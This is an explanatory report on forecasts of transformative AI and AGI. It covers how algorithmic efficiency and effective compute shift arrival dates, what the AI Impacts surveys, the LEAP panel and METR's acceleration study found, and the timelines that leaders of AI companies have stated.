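# Forecasts of transformative AI and how algorithmic progress moves them

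## What a timeline forecast is and how algorithms enter it

Transformative AI is AI that would change society about as much as the industrial revolution did. Researchers, companies and governments try to estimate when it might arrive so they know how long they have to prepare. Some forecasters ask AI researchers for their opinions or listen to people inside AI companies, while others extend trend lines or build mathematical models. Their forecasts differ by decades and have shifted by years, both earlier and later. One cause is algorithmic progress, the development of methods that get more capability from the same computing power. Its pace is hard to measure, it sometimes comes in jumps, and AI systems may now be speeding it up.

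### Dates as distributions

Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a probability distribution over the date at which AI reaches a stated milestone. For each year, it gives the probability that AI will have reached the milestone by then. This probability rises from near zero towards one, but it may level off below one if the forecaster thinks AI might never reach the milestone.

Few people have such a curve in mind. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes how survey analysts take a few pairs of years and probabilities from each person ("10% by this year, 50% by that one"), fit a continuous distribution to them, and then combine the distributions. A survey's headline date therefore depends partly on the analyst's choices.

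The headline figure is usually the median, the year by which the probability reaches 50%, but it is a poor guide to the rest of the distribution. Eli Lifland's forecast for the full automation of coding, in the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), has its 10th percentile in mid-2027, its median in mid-2032 and its 90th percentile in 2085. The 90th percentile is more than fifty years after the median, while the 10th is only five years before it. This long tail of late dates mostly reflects the possibility that the forecaster has misunderstood something basic, or that progress runs into an obstacle nobody has identified. Tails can also change while the median stays the same. In the same publication, Lifland's colleague Daniel Kokotajlo kept his model's median but shifted probability towards both earlier and later dates.

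Many forecasts are also conditional, meaning that they apply only if some assumption holds. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) told respondents to assume that human scientific activity continues without major negative disruption. Suppose someone gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2040 on that assumption, but sees a 20% chance of a disruption such as a large war, which would lower the milestone's chance to 10%. Their unconditional probability is 0.8 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 0.1, or 50%. The 60% and 50% figures express the same beliefs, so comparing one person's conditional forecast with another's unconditional one can make them appear to disagree when they don't.

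### What is supposed to arrive

The milestones being forecast differ at least as much as the forecasters do. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation that has since changed its name, adopted the term "transformative AI" in 2016 and found that most people underestimated how large a change it meant. In response, Muehlhauser's *What Open Philanthropy Means by “Transformative AI”* charted six measures of human empowerment and well-being across recorded history. These measures changed much more after the industrial revolution than they did after the Black Death or the two world wars, and AI would have to cause a change on that scale to count as transformative. Because this definition is based on consequences, without specifying what the AI must be able to do or how anyone would recognise its arrival, surveys and models use more precise milestones.

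Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is the best known of these, and its definition is the least settled. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) defines it as matching the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult, and measures it with a score from 0% to 100% based on ten equally weighted abilities that psychologists test in people. Astral Codex Ten's blog post *My AI Opinions* instead defines AGI by employment, as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs. Researchers can disagree about whether AGI exists even when given the same definition. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports an October 2026 poll in which the news site Cybernews gave 103 AI researchers one definition of AGI. Of these, 22.3% answered that it already exists, while 52.4% thought that reaching it requires a fundamental breakthrough. The sample is small,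 but it is hard to forecast when AGI will arrive if about a fifth of respondents think it already has.

High-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the milestone in the surveys that the research group AI Impacts has run since 2016, is far stricter. It is reached when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) introduced this definition but took the term from an earlier survey, in which a machine had only to carry out most human professions as well as a typical person. A 2019 survey, published in *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), used the same initials for another threshold, at which machines together do more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them.

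Wording of this kind can shift a date by half a century. Grace and colleagues also asked when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than people. Since occupations consist of tasks, the two milestones ought to fall close together. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but did not give the same chance of full automation of labor until 2116. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), the dates were 2042 and 2098 in the next round, which AI Impacts conducted in December 2024 and published in September 2026.

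The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, mostly avoids the word AGI and forecasts narrower milestones. The first is the Automated Coder, the point at which a leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The next is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the point at which the company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI.

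An Automated Coder could exist while machines still cannot wire a house, so its date should come well before that of high-level machine intelligence. Transformative AI has no definite place in this sequence, because a system that cannot do some human tasks might still transform the economy, while regulation and slow adoption might delay the effects of a system that can do everything for years. Astral Codex Ten gives only a 50% chance that AI will do half of knowledge-work jobs within ten years of being able to do 90% of them. Forecasts of 2032 and 2047 may therefore be about different events, so it makes sense to check this before comparing them.

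### From computing power to effective compute

Algorithms enter these forecasts through the amount of computation that training requires. A language model is a mathematical function with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. During training, a computer runs the model over a large body of text, compares its prediction of each next token (a word or part of a word) with the token that actually follows, and adjusts the parameters to reduce the error. The average error is called the loss. Physical compute is the number of arithmetic operations performed. For training, this is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens, so training a model with ten billion parameters on a trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10²² operations.

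Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as models and datasets grow. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, start from the version of this scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues published in 2022:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss, N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, and the other letters are constants that researchers estimate from data. E is the error that would remain no matter how large the model and dataset became. The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited data. Doubling N always divides the second term by the same factor, 2^α, so steady improvement requires repeatedly multiplying resources, which is why forecasters count compute in factors of ten.

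A better method gets further with the same resources. Ho and colleagues call one algorithm twice as good as another if it reaches the same benchmark result with half the compute. They write this into the scaling law by replacing N and D with "effective" parameters and data, which grow exponentially with a model's publication date even where the actual N and D stay fixed. Multiplying the two together gives the quantity that most timeline models use:

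effective compute = physical compute × algorithmic efficiency

Efficiency is measured relative to a reference method. If a new method is three times as efficient, a training run that uses it for 10²⁵ operations has an effective compute of 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The factor of three is the new method's compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the reference method would need to match it.

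A developer can use such a gain to reach an existing capability with less compute, which is catch-up progress, or to reach a new capability with the same compute, which is frontier progress. Arrival dates depend on frontier progress, and catch-up progress can happen without it. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a February 2026 newsletter essay from a research organisation that tracks AI trends, gives the example of distillation, in which a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation greatly reduces the compute needed for old capabilities, but it gives no access to new ones at the largest scale anyone has trained, because there is no larger model to learn from.

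The same essay lists other ways the identity is too simple. Much of what people call algorithmic efficiency may be better training data. A single efficiency figure also implies that a method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, but some methods are scale-dependent innovations, whose compute-equivalent gain grows with the amount of compute. For these methods, the two factors in the identity are not independent, so a developer who stops adding compute also misses some further efficiency gains.

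### Innovation cycles

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) describes efficiency gains as uneven, with long periods of small refinements between rare changes of architecture. Stating these gains as an annual rate makes them look steadier than this. An innovation cycle begins when a new method appears, often at a small scale where its advantage is modest. Developers scale it up and refine it, and the gains come quickly for a while, then shrink as the easy improvements run out, until another method takes over.

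One algorithmic advance was the transformer, the neural-network design that replaced the recurrent networks used in the leading language models of 2012. Epoch AI estimates that its introduction was worth almost two years of ordinary algorithmic progress. Reasoning models are a more recent advance. Developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts, to train these models to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI puts the efficiency gain from early reasoning models at roughly tenfold on some mathematics and science benchmarks. In an August 2025 entry in *AI software progress*, it says they were as big an improvement as the transformer, at least on some benchmarks. Epoch AI also thinks that reasoning training would plausibly have been wasted on a model as small as GPT-2, OpenAI's language model of 2019.

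Kokotajlo suspected at the end of 2025 that this cycle was approaching its later phase. Companies could multiply their spending on reinforcement learning quickly because it started as a small share of training compute, but once it makes up most of the total, it can grow only as fast as the total does. The forecast date depends heavily on whether the forecaster treats a burst of progress as temporary or as the new normal rate.

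### A worked example

Suppose a milestone needs 1,000 times the effective compute of today's best model. If physical compute grows 5x a year and algorithmic efficiency grows 3x a year, effective compute grows 15x a year. The milestone arrives after t years, where 15^t = 1,000, so t = ln 1,000 / ln 15, or about 2.55 years. These inputs are assumptions chosen for illustration, though 3x a year is close to Ho and colleagues' central estimate.

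If a new method delivered a one-off tenfold gain in efficiency today, about the size of Epoch AI's figure for early reasoning models, only a factor of 100 would remain and the wait would fall to 1.70 years. If no such method appeared and efficiency grew at just 1.5x a year, the wait would rise to 3.43 years. A rate that low is plausible, since Gundlach, in *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress*, estimates about 1.6x a year when data and model size stay fixed.

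| Compute growth per year | Efficiency growth per year | One-off gain | Years to the milestone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5x | 3x | none | 2.55 |
| 5x | 3x | 10x | 1.70 |
| 5x | 1.5x | none | 3.43 |
| 1.5x | 3x | none | 4.59 |
| 1.5x | 3x | 10x | 3.06 |

In the last two rows, compute growth has dropped to 1.5x a year and efficiency growth is back at 3x. The milestone is further off, and the same tenfold gain now saves 1.53 years instead of 0.85. A one-off gain saves exactly the time the ordinary trend would have taken to produce it, and a slower trend takes longer to produce a tenfold gain. Breakthroughs therefore move dates more when compute growth has slowed.

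The one-time tenfold gain brings the milestone forward by 0.85 years at the original growth rates, whether reaching it takes a thousandfold or a millionfold increase. Slower efficiency growth delays it by 0.88 years in the first case and 1.76 in the second, because a lasting change in the growth rate has a larger effect the longer the wait.

The factor of 1,000 is the weakest assumption, because nobody knows what factor any of the milestones above requires. If it were 100, the first row would be 1.70 years, and if it were a million, 5.10 years. If the researchers who expect to need a fundamental breakthrough are right, today's methods may not reach the milestones whatever the factor.

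The growth rates will also change. The AI Futures Project sees a significant chance that growth in compute and other inputs slows in the near future, as companies reach the limits of chip production, investment and energy. Efficiency growth might slow too, to the extent that past gains came from scale-dependent innovations, and the last two rows of the table would then be too optimistic. But *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that AI systems now carry out major parts of AI research and development, which could make efficiency grow faster than it has in the past.

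A slowdown also delays distant milestones more than near ones. If effective compute grows 15x a year for three years and 4.5x a year after that, a milestone that requires 1,000 times the starting amount still arrives in 2.55 years, before the slowdown begins. One that requires a million times the starting amount takes 6.78 years, instead of 5.10 without the slowdown. A forecaster who is unsure how much effective compute is required and expects growth to slow will get a lopsided distribution like Lifland's, with early dates bunched together and late ones spread over decades.

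## Surveys of researchers and panels of forecasters

Asking people for their forecasts is the most direct way to get a timeline. AI Impacts has surveyed machine-learning researchers four times since 2016, and the Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict events, has put similar questions to a standing panel since 2025. The latest median forecasts range from 2042 for one milestone to 2098 for another that sounds almost the same. The dates depend heavily on how the question is worded, and the results include little information about how respondents expect AI to reach the milestones.

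### The AI Impacts surveys

For its 2016 and 2022 surveys, AI Impacts emailed authors from two leading machine-learning conferences, NeurIPS and ICML. In 2023 it widened the search to five conferences and a journal. Each respondent gets a random selection of the questions, so each forecast is based on fewer people than took the survey. In 2023, 1,714 people gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people) and 774 gave dates for full automation of labor (machines that do the work of every occupation better and more cheaply than people).

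| Survey | Responses | Response rate | 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence | 50% chance of full automation of labor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | 352 | 21% | 2061 | 2138 |
| June–August 2022 | 738 | 17% | 2060 | 2164 |
| Autumn 2023 | 2,778 | 15% | 2047 | 2116 |
| December 2024 | 2,052 | 10% | 2042 | 2098 |

The 2138 in the first row is 2016 plus the 122-year wait given in *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?*. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave 2059 for the second row, but Grace and colleagues changed it to 2060 when they cleaned the data again. For the last round, Portfolio reports that AI Impacts removed people it had invited by mistake, leaving 1,580 respondents in the analysis.

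Researchers' forecast date for high-level machine intelligence hardly changed between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then moved 13 years earlier in the survey about fourteen months after that. ChatGPT and GPT-4 were released between those last two surveys. The newer survey also drew on researchers from more publication venues, but Grace and colleagues found that this had no notable effect on opinion. Forecasts for nearer milestones changed much less. For 32 specific tasks included in both surveys, such as folding laundry or writing a hit song, the median date moved earlier by only a year on average, and 11 of the 32 dates moved later.

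The best-known median has moved steadily closer, but other dates in the series have moved in both directions. The date for full automation of labor moved 26 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier, then another 18 years earlier. The year by which respondents gave high-level machine intelligence a 10% chance of arriving was 2025 in the first survey, 2029 in the second and 2027 in the third.

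### How the answers become one date

AI Impacts fits a gamma distribution, a smooth curve with two adjustable parameters, to each respondent's three pairs of years and probabilities. It chooses the parameters that minimise the squared differences between the curve's probabilities and the stated ones. It then averages the curves year by year and reports the year in which the average reaches 50%.

A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points. In one of Adamczewski's examples, a respondent gave a milestone a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives it 99.98%. This lowers the chance that it takes longer from 1 in 10 to 1 in 5,000. Adamczewski refitted the 2023 data with more flexible curves that match all three points exactly, and the combined forecast barely changed because most of the original fits were acceptable.

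The averaging has a larger effect. If one person gives a milestone a 90% chance by 2047 and another gives it 10%, the average is 50%, although neither thinks the chances are even. Adamczewski found a similar split in the real data when he plotted respondents' probabilities of full automation by 2080 and by 2100, with one large cluster near zero and another near one.

Averaging the years instead would be worse, because a few respondents give enormous numbers. Among people who gave a year, the mean wait for a 50% chance of full automation was about 784,000 years, while the median was 70. Adamczewski prefers to take the median respondent's probability in each year, though he has very little confidence that this is an improvement. He also pools the answers about tasks and occupations. With those choices, the 2023 survey gives a 20% chance of full automation by 2048, 50% by 2073 and 80% by 2103.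 The published method reaches 80% in 2110 for high-level machine intelligence and in 2843 for full automation of labor.

None of these summaries shows how much the respondents differ. In Adamczewski's analysis, a quarter of them put the chance of automation by 2048 below 1%, and another quarter put it above 60%. The respondents may not realise how much they differ. When Grace and colleagues asked some of them how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the date of high-level machine intelligence, only 10% answered "a lot".

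### Sensitivity to wording

Some of this apparent disagreement comes from how the questions are framed. AI Impacts asks half its respondents for the year by which a milestone has a given probability of happening (fixed-probabilities) and the other half for the probability that it happens within a given number of years (fixed-years). Both versions ask for points on the same probability curve, so they should produce the same forecast. In 2023, the fixed-probabilities group gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance within 17 years, while the fixed-years group gave it the same chance within 34 years.

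The published date of 2047 combines the two versions of the question with equal weight. Using only one version would have given 2040 or 2057. Grace and colleagues don't know which version is more accurate, and *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* found no clear guidance in earlier research on forecasting. But the shift towards earlier dates doesn't depend on the choice, because even 2057 was only 34 years away in 2023, compared with the combined 37 years of the 2022 survey. Changes between rounds are better evidence than the dates, provided AI Impacts keeps the wording the same.

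The gap between tasks and occupations is larger, at 69 years in 2023 and 56 in the latest round, and it has appeared in every survey. Grace and colleagues can't explain it, but they suggest several possible causes. Only the question about high-level machine intelligence tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. People asked about full automation of labor first consider four jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher) and then try to name an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Thinking about hard cases might lead them to give later dates. Respondents may also imagine physical work when they read "occupation" but not when they read "task", or they may estimate when employers will actually replace people, despite the instruction to consider only what is feasible.

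A rough calculation shows that the assumption of no disruption can't by itself explain much of the gap between the two forecasts. The 2023 respondents gave full automation of labor a 20% chance by 2051, while the other group gave high-level machine intelligence slightly more than 50%, assuming no disruption. Suppose the two milestones are the same and a disruption would rule out both by 2051. The chance of avoiding a disruption would then have to be at most 0.2 / 0.5, or 40%, so respondents would have to see at least a 60% chance of a major breakdown of science before 2051.

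Publications that give a date from the survey mostly give only the earlier one. Adamczewski looked at 20 publications that cited the 2023 results and found seven that gave at least one of the two dates. Six gave only the date for high-level machine intelligence, one gave both, and none gave only the date for full automation. He notes that a purist might call expert opinion undefined or unstable here, since the same population gives such different answers to what looks like one question.

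### Who answers

Response rates have fallen by half since 2016, which would bias the results if the people who reply have unusual views. For the first survey, the researchers compared respondents with a random sample of non-respondents, who had more citations on average (4,528 against 2,741) and had spent longer in the field (11.1 years against 8.6). Neither citations nor seniority predicted the dates respondents gave, so these differences probably had little effect on the result. This comparison can't show whether people ignored the invitation because they thought the subject was silly.

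Where respondents took their first degree made a much larger difference. In 2016, those who had studied in Asia expected high-level machine intelligence in 30 years, and those who had studied in North America expected it in 74. By 2023, the gap between Asia and all other regions combined was 11 years. A survey's median can therefore change if the mix of countries where respondents studied changes.

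The choice of conference also affects the forecasts. In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) surveyed people at two large general AI conferences and one devoted to human-level AI, all held in 2018. Attendees of the human-level AI conference gave earlier dates and expressed less uncertainty. Across all three conferences, the median respondent gave a 50% chance that AI could automate 90% of the tasks people are paid to do within 25 years, and 99% within 50 years. Raising the threshold from 90% to 99% doubled the median time, which may help explain why definitions that require every task produce late dates.

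*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting methods, warns that surveys may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. The latest AI Impacts sample may have the opposite bias. According to Portfolio, it probably includes too few people from the leading AI companies, because these companies now publish less at the venues where AI Impacts finds people to survey. The responses were also more than 18 months old when they were published in September 2026.

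### What respondents believe about the causes of progress

AI Impacts came closest to asking respondents for a model of AI progress in 2023, when it asked how much slower AI would have advanced over the past decade with only half as much of a given input. The five inputs were researcher effort, falling computing costs, work on training data, funding and progress in algorithms. Respondents thought that a smaller fall in computing costs would have slowed AI the most, and that halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress would have slowed it the least. Grace and colleagues emphasise that the differences were modest and that respondents considered all five inputs substantial, and take this as evidence against the common view that cheap computing dominates.

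The question was too imprecise for this result to show that respondents gave algorithms a low rating. It defined half as much progress in computing costs as a fall half as large on a logarithmic scale, so that a hundredfold fall becomes a tenfold one, but it didn't define "half as much progress in algorithms". If efficiency grows 3x a year, it rises by a factor of about 59,000 over a decade. Halving that on a logarithmic scale leaves a factor of 243, equivalent to losing five years of algorithmic progress, while halving the factor itself leaves about 29,500, equivalent to losing less than eight months. Respondents could have had either in mind, or half as many new ideas. Many answered 0% or 100%, meaning that halving an input would have made no difference or stopped progress entirely, and Grace and colleagues suspect that some people misunderstood the question.

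The low rating for researcher effort is relevant to forecasts in which AI takes over AI research. If halving the number of researchers would have slowed progress only a little, adding many artificial ones might also speed it up only a little. But human researchers have to share limited computing power, and respondents may have assumed that the least productive half would leave, though the survey doesn't record their reasons.

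Respondents also assessed an argument that once AI does nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster within five years. In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the median respondent thought this argument about as likely as not to be broadly correct. In each survey, the median estimate of the chance of a dramatic speed-up was 20% within two years of high-level machine intelligence and 80% within thirty. These answers stayed the same while the forecast date of high-level machine intelligence moved 13 years earlier, so a stronger belief in the feedback loop can't easily explain the shift.

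The 2016 survey answers about automating AI research are hard to reconcile with any single model. The median estimate for automating the work of an AI researcher ranged from 80 to 124 years, depending on where respondents had studied. The combined forecast for machines that can do every task, which must include AI research, was 45 years. Different respondents, drawn at random from the same population, answered the two questions. A forecaster who expected AI to speed up its own development on the way to high-level machine intelligence would expect the automation of AI research to come before high-level machine intelligence.

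In 2016, a third of respondents said they had thought "very little" or "a little" about when high-level machine intelligence would arrive. Their estimates count as much in the average as those of someone who has studied the growth of effective compute. Averaging can cancel out errors, but only if they don't all point the same way, and it can't add a factor that hardly anyone considered.

The October 2026 Cybernews poll has a similar problem. Besides the 22.3% of researchers who thought AGI already exists, Playtech reports that 24.3% expected it within two years and 19.4% in three to five. Together, these groups make up 68 of the 103 respondents. But 54 respondents thought AGI needs a fundamental breakthrough, so at least 19 of the 68 must be among them. Some may expect a breakthrough very soon, while others may have said both that AGI exists and that it awaits a discovery. The totals don't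 show how many fall into each group.

### The LEAP panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) addresses some of these weaknesses by surveying the same people every month. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes a panel of computer scientists, economists and technologists, alongside members of the public. The institute also surveys superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate predictions on general questions but may know less about AI.

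In its April and May 2026 survey wave, the institute asked when AGI would arrive, using a demanding definition. An AI system must be commercially available and, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperform a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks. Running it must also cost no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists forecast when more than half of the panel would agree that such a system exists, so a delay in recognising it would make the date later.

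In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median expert gave an 80% chance that transformative AI will arrive before 2100. If it does, the median arrival year is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median year of 2047.

The 2050 median is conditional on AGI arriving this century, so it leaves out the 20% chance that it doesn't. With that chance included, the median is the year when the conditional probability reaches 62.5%, because 0.8 × 62.5% is 50%. A straight line between the published points for 2050 and 2065 puts that year at around 2057. This is approximate, since it combines the medians of two separate answers, but the unconditional median must be several years later than the one usually quoted.

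The same panellists expect rapid progress in the near term. The institute asked when an AI model would complete software tasks that take a skilled person at least eight hours, with an 80% success rate. The median expert said 2030 and the median superforecaster said 2028. Both groups predicted that models would handle tasks of about three and a half hours by the end of 2026, and one model had already reached just over three hours before the survey closed. Superforecasters therefore expect AGI to arrive almost two decades after AI can reliably complete eight-hour software tasks. They may expect the remaining occupations to be much harder for AI, or may not have connected the two forecasts.

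Panellists also rated the likely impact of AI in 2040 on a ten-point scale where electricity is a "technology of the century" and agriculture a "technology of the millennium". Experts gave a 35% chance, on average, that AI would reach the level of agriculture or higher, but their AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The first figure is a mean and the second comes from medians, but panellists apparently think that AI could be enormously important before it meets the institute's definition of AGI. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered both times, expected impact rose over nine months by 0.20 points for experts and 0.39 for superforecasters.

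LEAP's experts are also divided. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that in a 2025 survey wave, a quarter of them gave an 81% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem (one of a set of famous open problems in mathematics) by 2040, while another quarter gave only 30%. According to Portfolio, the experts as a group expect much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do.

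### Forecasting an acceleration of AI research

In 2025, METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, worked with the Forecasting Research Institute on a smaller study that asked about the feedback loop directly. They recruited ten superforecasters and eight experts with experience in AI research or in forecasting AI progress. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* asked them for the probability that effective compute would grow by at least as large a factor in some two-year period before 2029 as it had in the six years from the start of 2018.

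This is a threefold acceleration, and because effective compute grows by multiplication, it cubes the annual growth factor. At the illustrative 15x a year used earlier, six years of growth multiplies effective compute by about 11 million. Fitting that into two years requires growth of about 3,400x a year.

METR's definition also had to cover improvements that scaling laws don't capture. Many earlier studies judged two models equally capable if they predicted text equally well, which ignores most of the benefit of reasoning training. METR instead asked participants to imagine a panel of experts comparing the models' economic value, and to assume a team had about three months to adapt the older algorithms to more compute.

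The median expert gave the acceleration a 20% chance and the median superforecaster 8%. Neither group thought physical compute was likely to speed up much. Both groups considered improvements made after a model is first trained the most likely source of rapid acceleration, so their forecasts depend mainly on better methods.

Participants then repeated the forecast, assuming that AI had achieved certain results by 2027. If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the medians became 20.5% for experts and 18% for superforecasters. METR concludes that this evidence would resolve most of the disagreement. However, almost all of the change came from the superforecasters. The experts' median barely moved, although such a result should have made the feedback loop seem more likely. With eight people, individual changes may have cancelled out. The experts may also have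 already expected such a result, or thought that little time would remain for an acceleration before 2029.

Success on RE-Bench, a set of research-engineering tasks that take about a day, did not change the forecasts of experts or superforecasters much, because many participants already expected AI to master it by 2027. One participant argued that accelerating AI research takes novelty and open-ended planning, which the benchmark hardly tests. Experts thought a threefold acceleration was more likely than not if a panel of specialists agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical.

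The groups differed far more about what an acceleration would do to the world. METR asked about four extreme events, including a doubling or halving of global energy consumption within one year. The experts' median probability was above 18% for each event, while the superforecasters' was below 0.5%. Both groups gave higher estimates when they assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration, but the gap remained. In their written explanations, experts generally took such an acceleration to mean that AGI had arrived and would massively change energy use. Superforecasters disagreed about whether it implied AGI, and they expected physical limits and human intervention to prevent most of the effects.

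METR describes the results as only suggestive, because the sample was tiny and participants' answers to several questions differed by orders of magnitude. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed a larger group of 25 AI researchers for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. These researchers broadly agreed that AI would progress from assisting with code and mathematics to developing AI autonomously, but they too disagreed, in their case about what would happen after that. Seventeen expected companies or governments to increasingly reserve the systems most capable of AI research for internal use, which would leave outside forecasters judging the pace of progress from weaker systems.

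## Forecasts by people inside AI companies

People who work at AI companies can use new models months before the public and know how their colleagues built them. Their forecasts are much earlier than those of surveyed researchers. Leaders of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI mostly name years from 2027 to 2029, while the median LEAP expert gives 2050, even assuming AGI arrives this century. Better information could explain the gap, but so could the companies' interest in convincing people that AI is close.

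### A selection of forecasts

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has given similar dates since early 2025. At Davos that January, according to The Free Press Journal's *It's Soon* (2026), he expected AI to outperform nearly everyone at nearly every task in two to three years, between January 2027 and January 2028. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (June 2026), he expected "powerful AI", which he also calls a country of geniuses in a datacenter, if scaling laws hold for another year or two, which would be between June 2027 and June 2028. Over the seventeen months between these forecasts, his window moved about five months later, though the two milestones may not be identical.

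Amodei became more alarmed in the autumn of 2026. In September, he wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly because it was getting better at building the next generation of AI. By the end of November, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026), he thought AI still couldn't build its own successor without human involvement, but might be able to in the near future.

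In May 2026, Jack Clark, another Anthropic co-founder, had already given that milestone about a 30% chance by 2027 and roughly 60% by the end of 2028, leaving roughly a 40% chance that it happens later or never. Few insiders give probabilities for two dates. If "by 2027" means by the end of that year, his median falls around September 2028.

OpenAI has published a target rather than a forecast. In *Research acceleration* (2026), it aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. This system would work under human supervision, so it is a less demanding milestone than Clark's. The target also comes with no probability, and a company may choose an ambitious target to motivate its staff. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, gives no clear probability either. According to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits* (2026), he thinks AI-driven research could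 produce many advances in quick succession in pretraining, the first stage of training, which uses a large body of data, "as soon as 2027".

Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, has changed his forecast much more than Amodei has. Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026) gives his estimates as five to ten years in December 2025, around 2030 or sooner in May 2026, and two to three years in October 2026. Over those ten months, his earliest date moved up by about two years and his latest by about six. The Free Press Journal notes that news outlets disagree about his earlier ranges, so exactly how much his forecast changed is uncertain.

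Hassabis sets a demanding milestone for AGI: a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. As a test, he has proposed training a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 to see whether it can derive general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. In April 2026 he said that AI still lacked continuous learning, reliable memory and consistent reasoning. His dates therefore assume that researchers will solve these problems within about three years, so he is forecasting algorithmic progress as well as AGI.

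His co-founder Shane Legg uses a lower threshold for AGI. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI" by 2028* defines minimal AGI as an agent that can do the cognitive tasks most people typically do. Full AGI, which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, would follow three to six years later. In 2011, Legg first published a forecast of a 50% chance by 2028, and he was still "comfortable" with it in September 2026, according to CNA's *DeepMind co-founder warns AI capabilities must not outrun safety controls, FT reports*. He brought his forecast forward on 25 November, according to VentureBeat's *AI is collapsing centuries of math and science research into days* (2026), and his new figure is reportedly 65%.

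Legg's number stayed the same for fifteen years, but the probability he gives to the remaining years must have risen. If in 2011 he had spread the 50% evenly over the seventeen years to the end of 2028, and AGI hadn't arrived by the start of 2026, the chance of it arriving in the last three years would have been only 15%. Either he always expected most of the probability to fall near the end, or later evidence raised his estimate, or "minimal AGI" is an easier milestone than the human-level AI he first had in mind. The rise from 50% to 65% is modest by comparison, since it requires evidence only about 1.9 times as likely if AGI will arrive by 2028 as if it won't.

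Others who have worked inside AI companies expect a longer wait. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI who later led AI at Tesla, said in October 2025 that AGI was about a decade away. Yann LeCun, who led AI research at Meta for about ten years, said in September 2026 that large language models are "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. He has co-founded a company to pursue a different approach, in which AI learns to predict how the physical world behaves. If he is right, more efficient training of language models won't bring human-level AI much closer.

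| Forecaster | Date of statement | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karpathy | October 2025 | AGI | about ten years |
| Clark | May 2026 | AI builds its successor without humans | about 30% by 2027, 60% by end of 2028 |
| Amodei | June 2026 | "powerful AI" | likely after one or two more years of scaling |
| OpenAI | September 2026 | automated AI researcher under supervision | target of March 2028 |
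| LeCun | September 2026 | human-level intelligence | not with large language models |
| Hassabis | October 2026 | full range of human cognitive abilities | two to three years |
| Legg | November 2026 | minimal AGI | reportedly 65% by 2028 |

### The reasons they give

Outsiders can assess the reasoning behind many of these forecasts. Amodei's June forecast extrapolates from scaling laws, which he says have more than a decade of evidence behind them. Legg's also began as an extrapolation. According to IT之家's *谷歌 DeepMind 联合创始人：到 2028 年人类有 50% 的可能实现 AGI*, he read a book by the futurist Ray Kurzweil in 2001 and accepted its claims that computing power and data would grow exponentially for decades. By 2023, he thought there was already enough computing power for AGI, and that the next step was to train models on more data than a person could experience in a lifetime.

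Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI lab, argues that AI can soon automate its own research, according to ETV Bharat's *Superintelligence Is Near, Warns Meta's Alexandr Wang* (2026). He points to the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem from 1859, which a mathematician affiliated with Anthropic proved in November 2026 using the company's model Claude. Wang says AI research demands much less intellect than this proof, and that AI now mainly lacks context and know-how.

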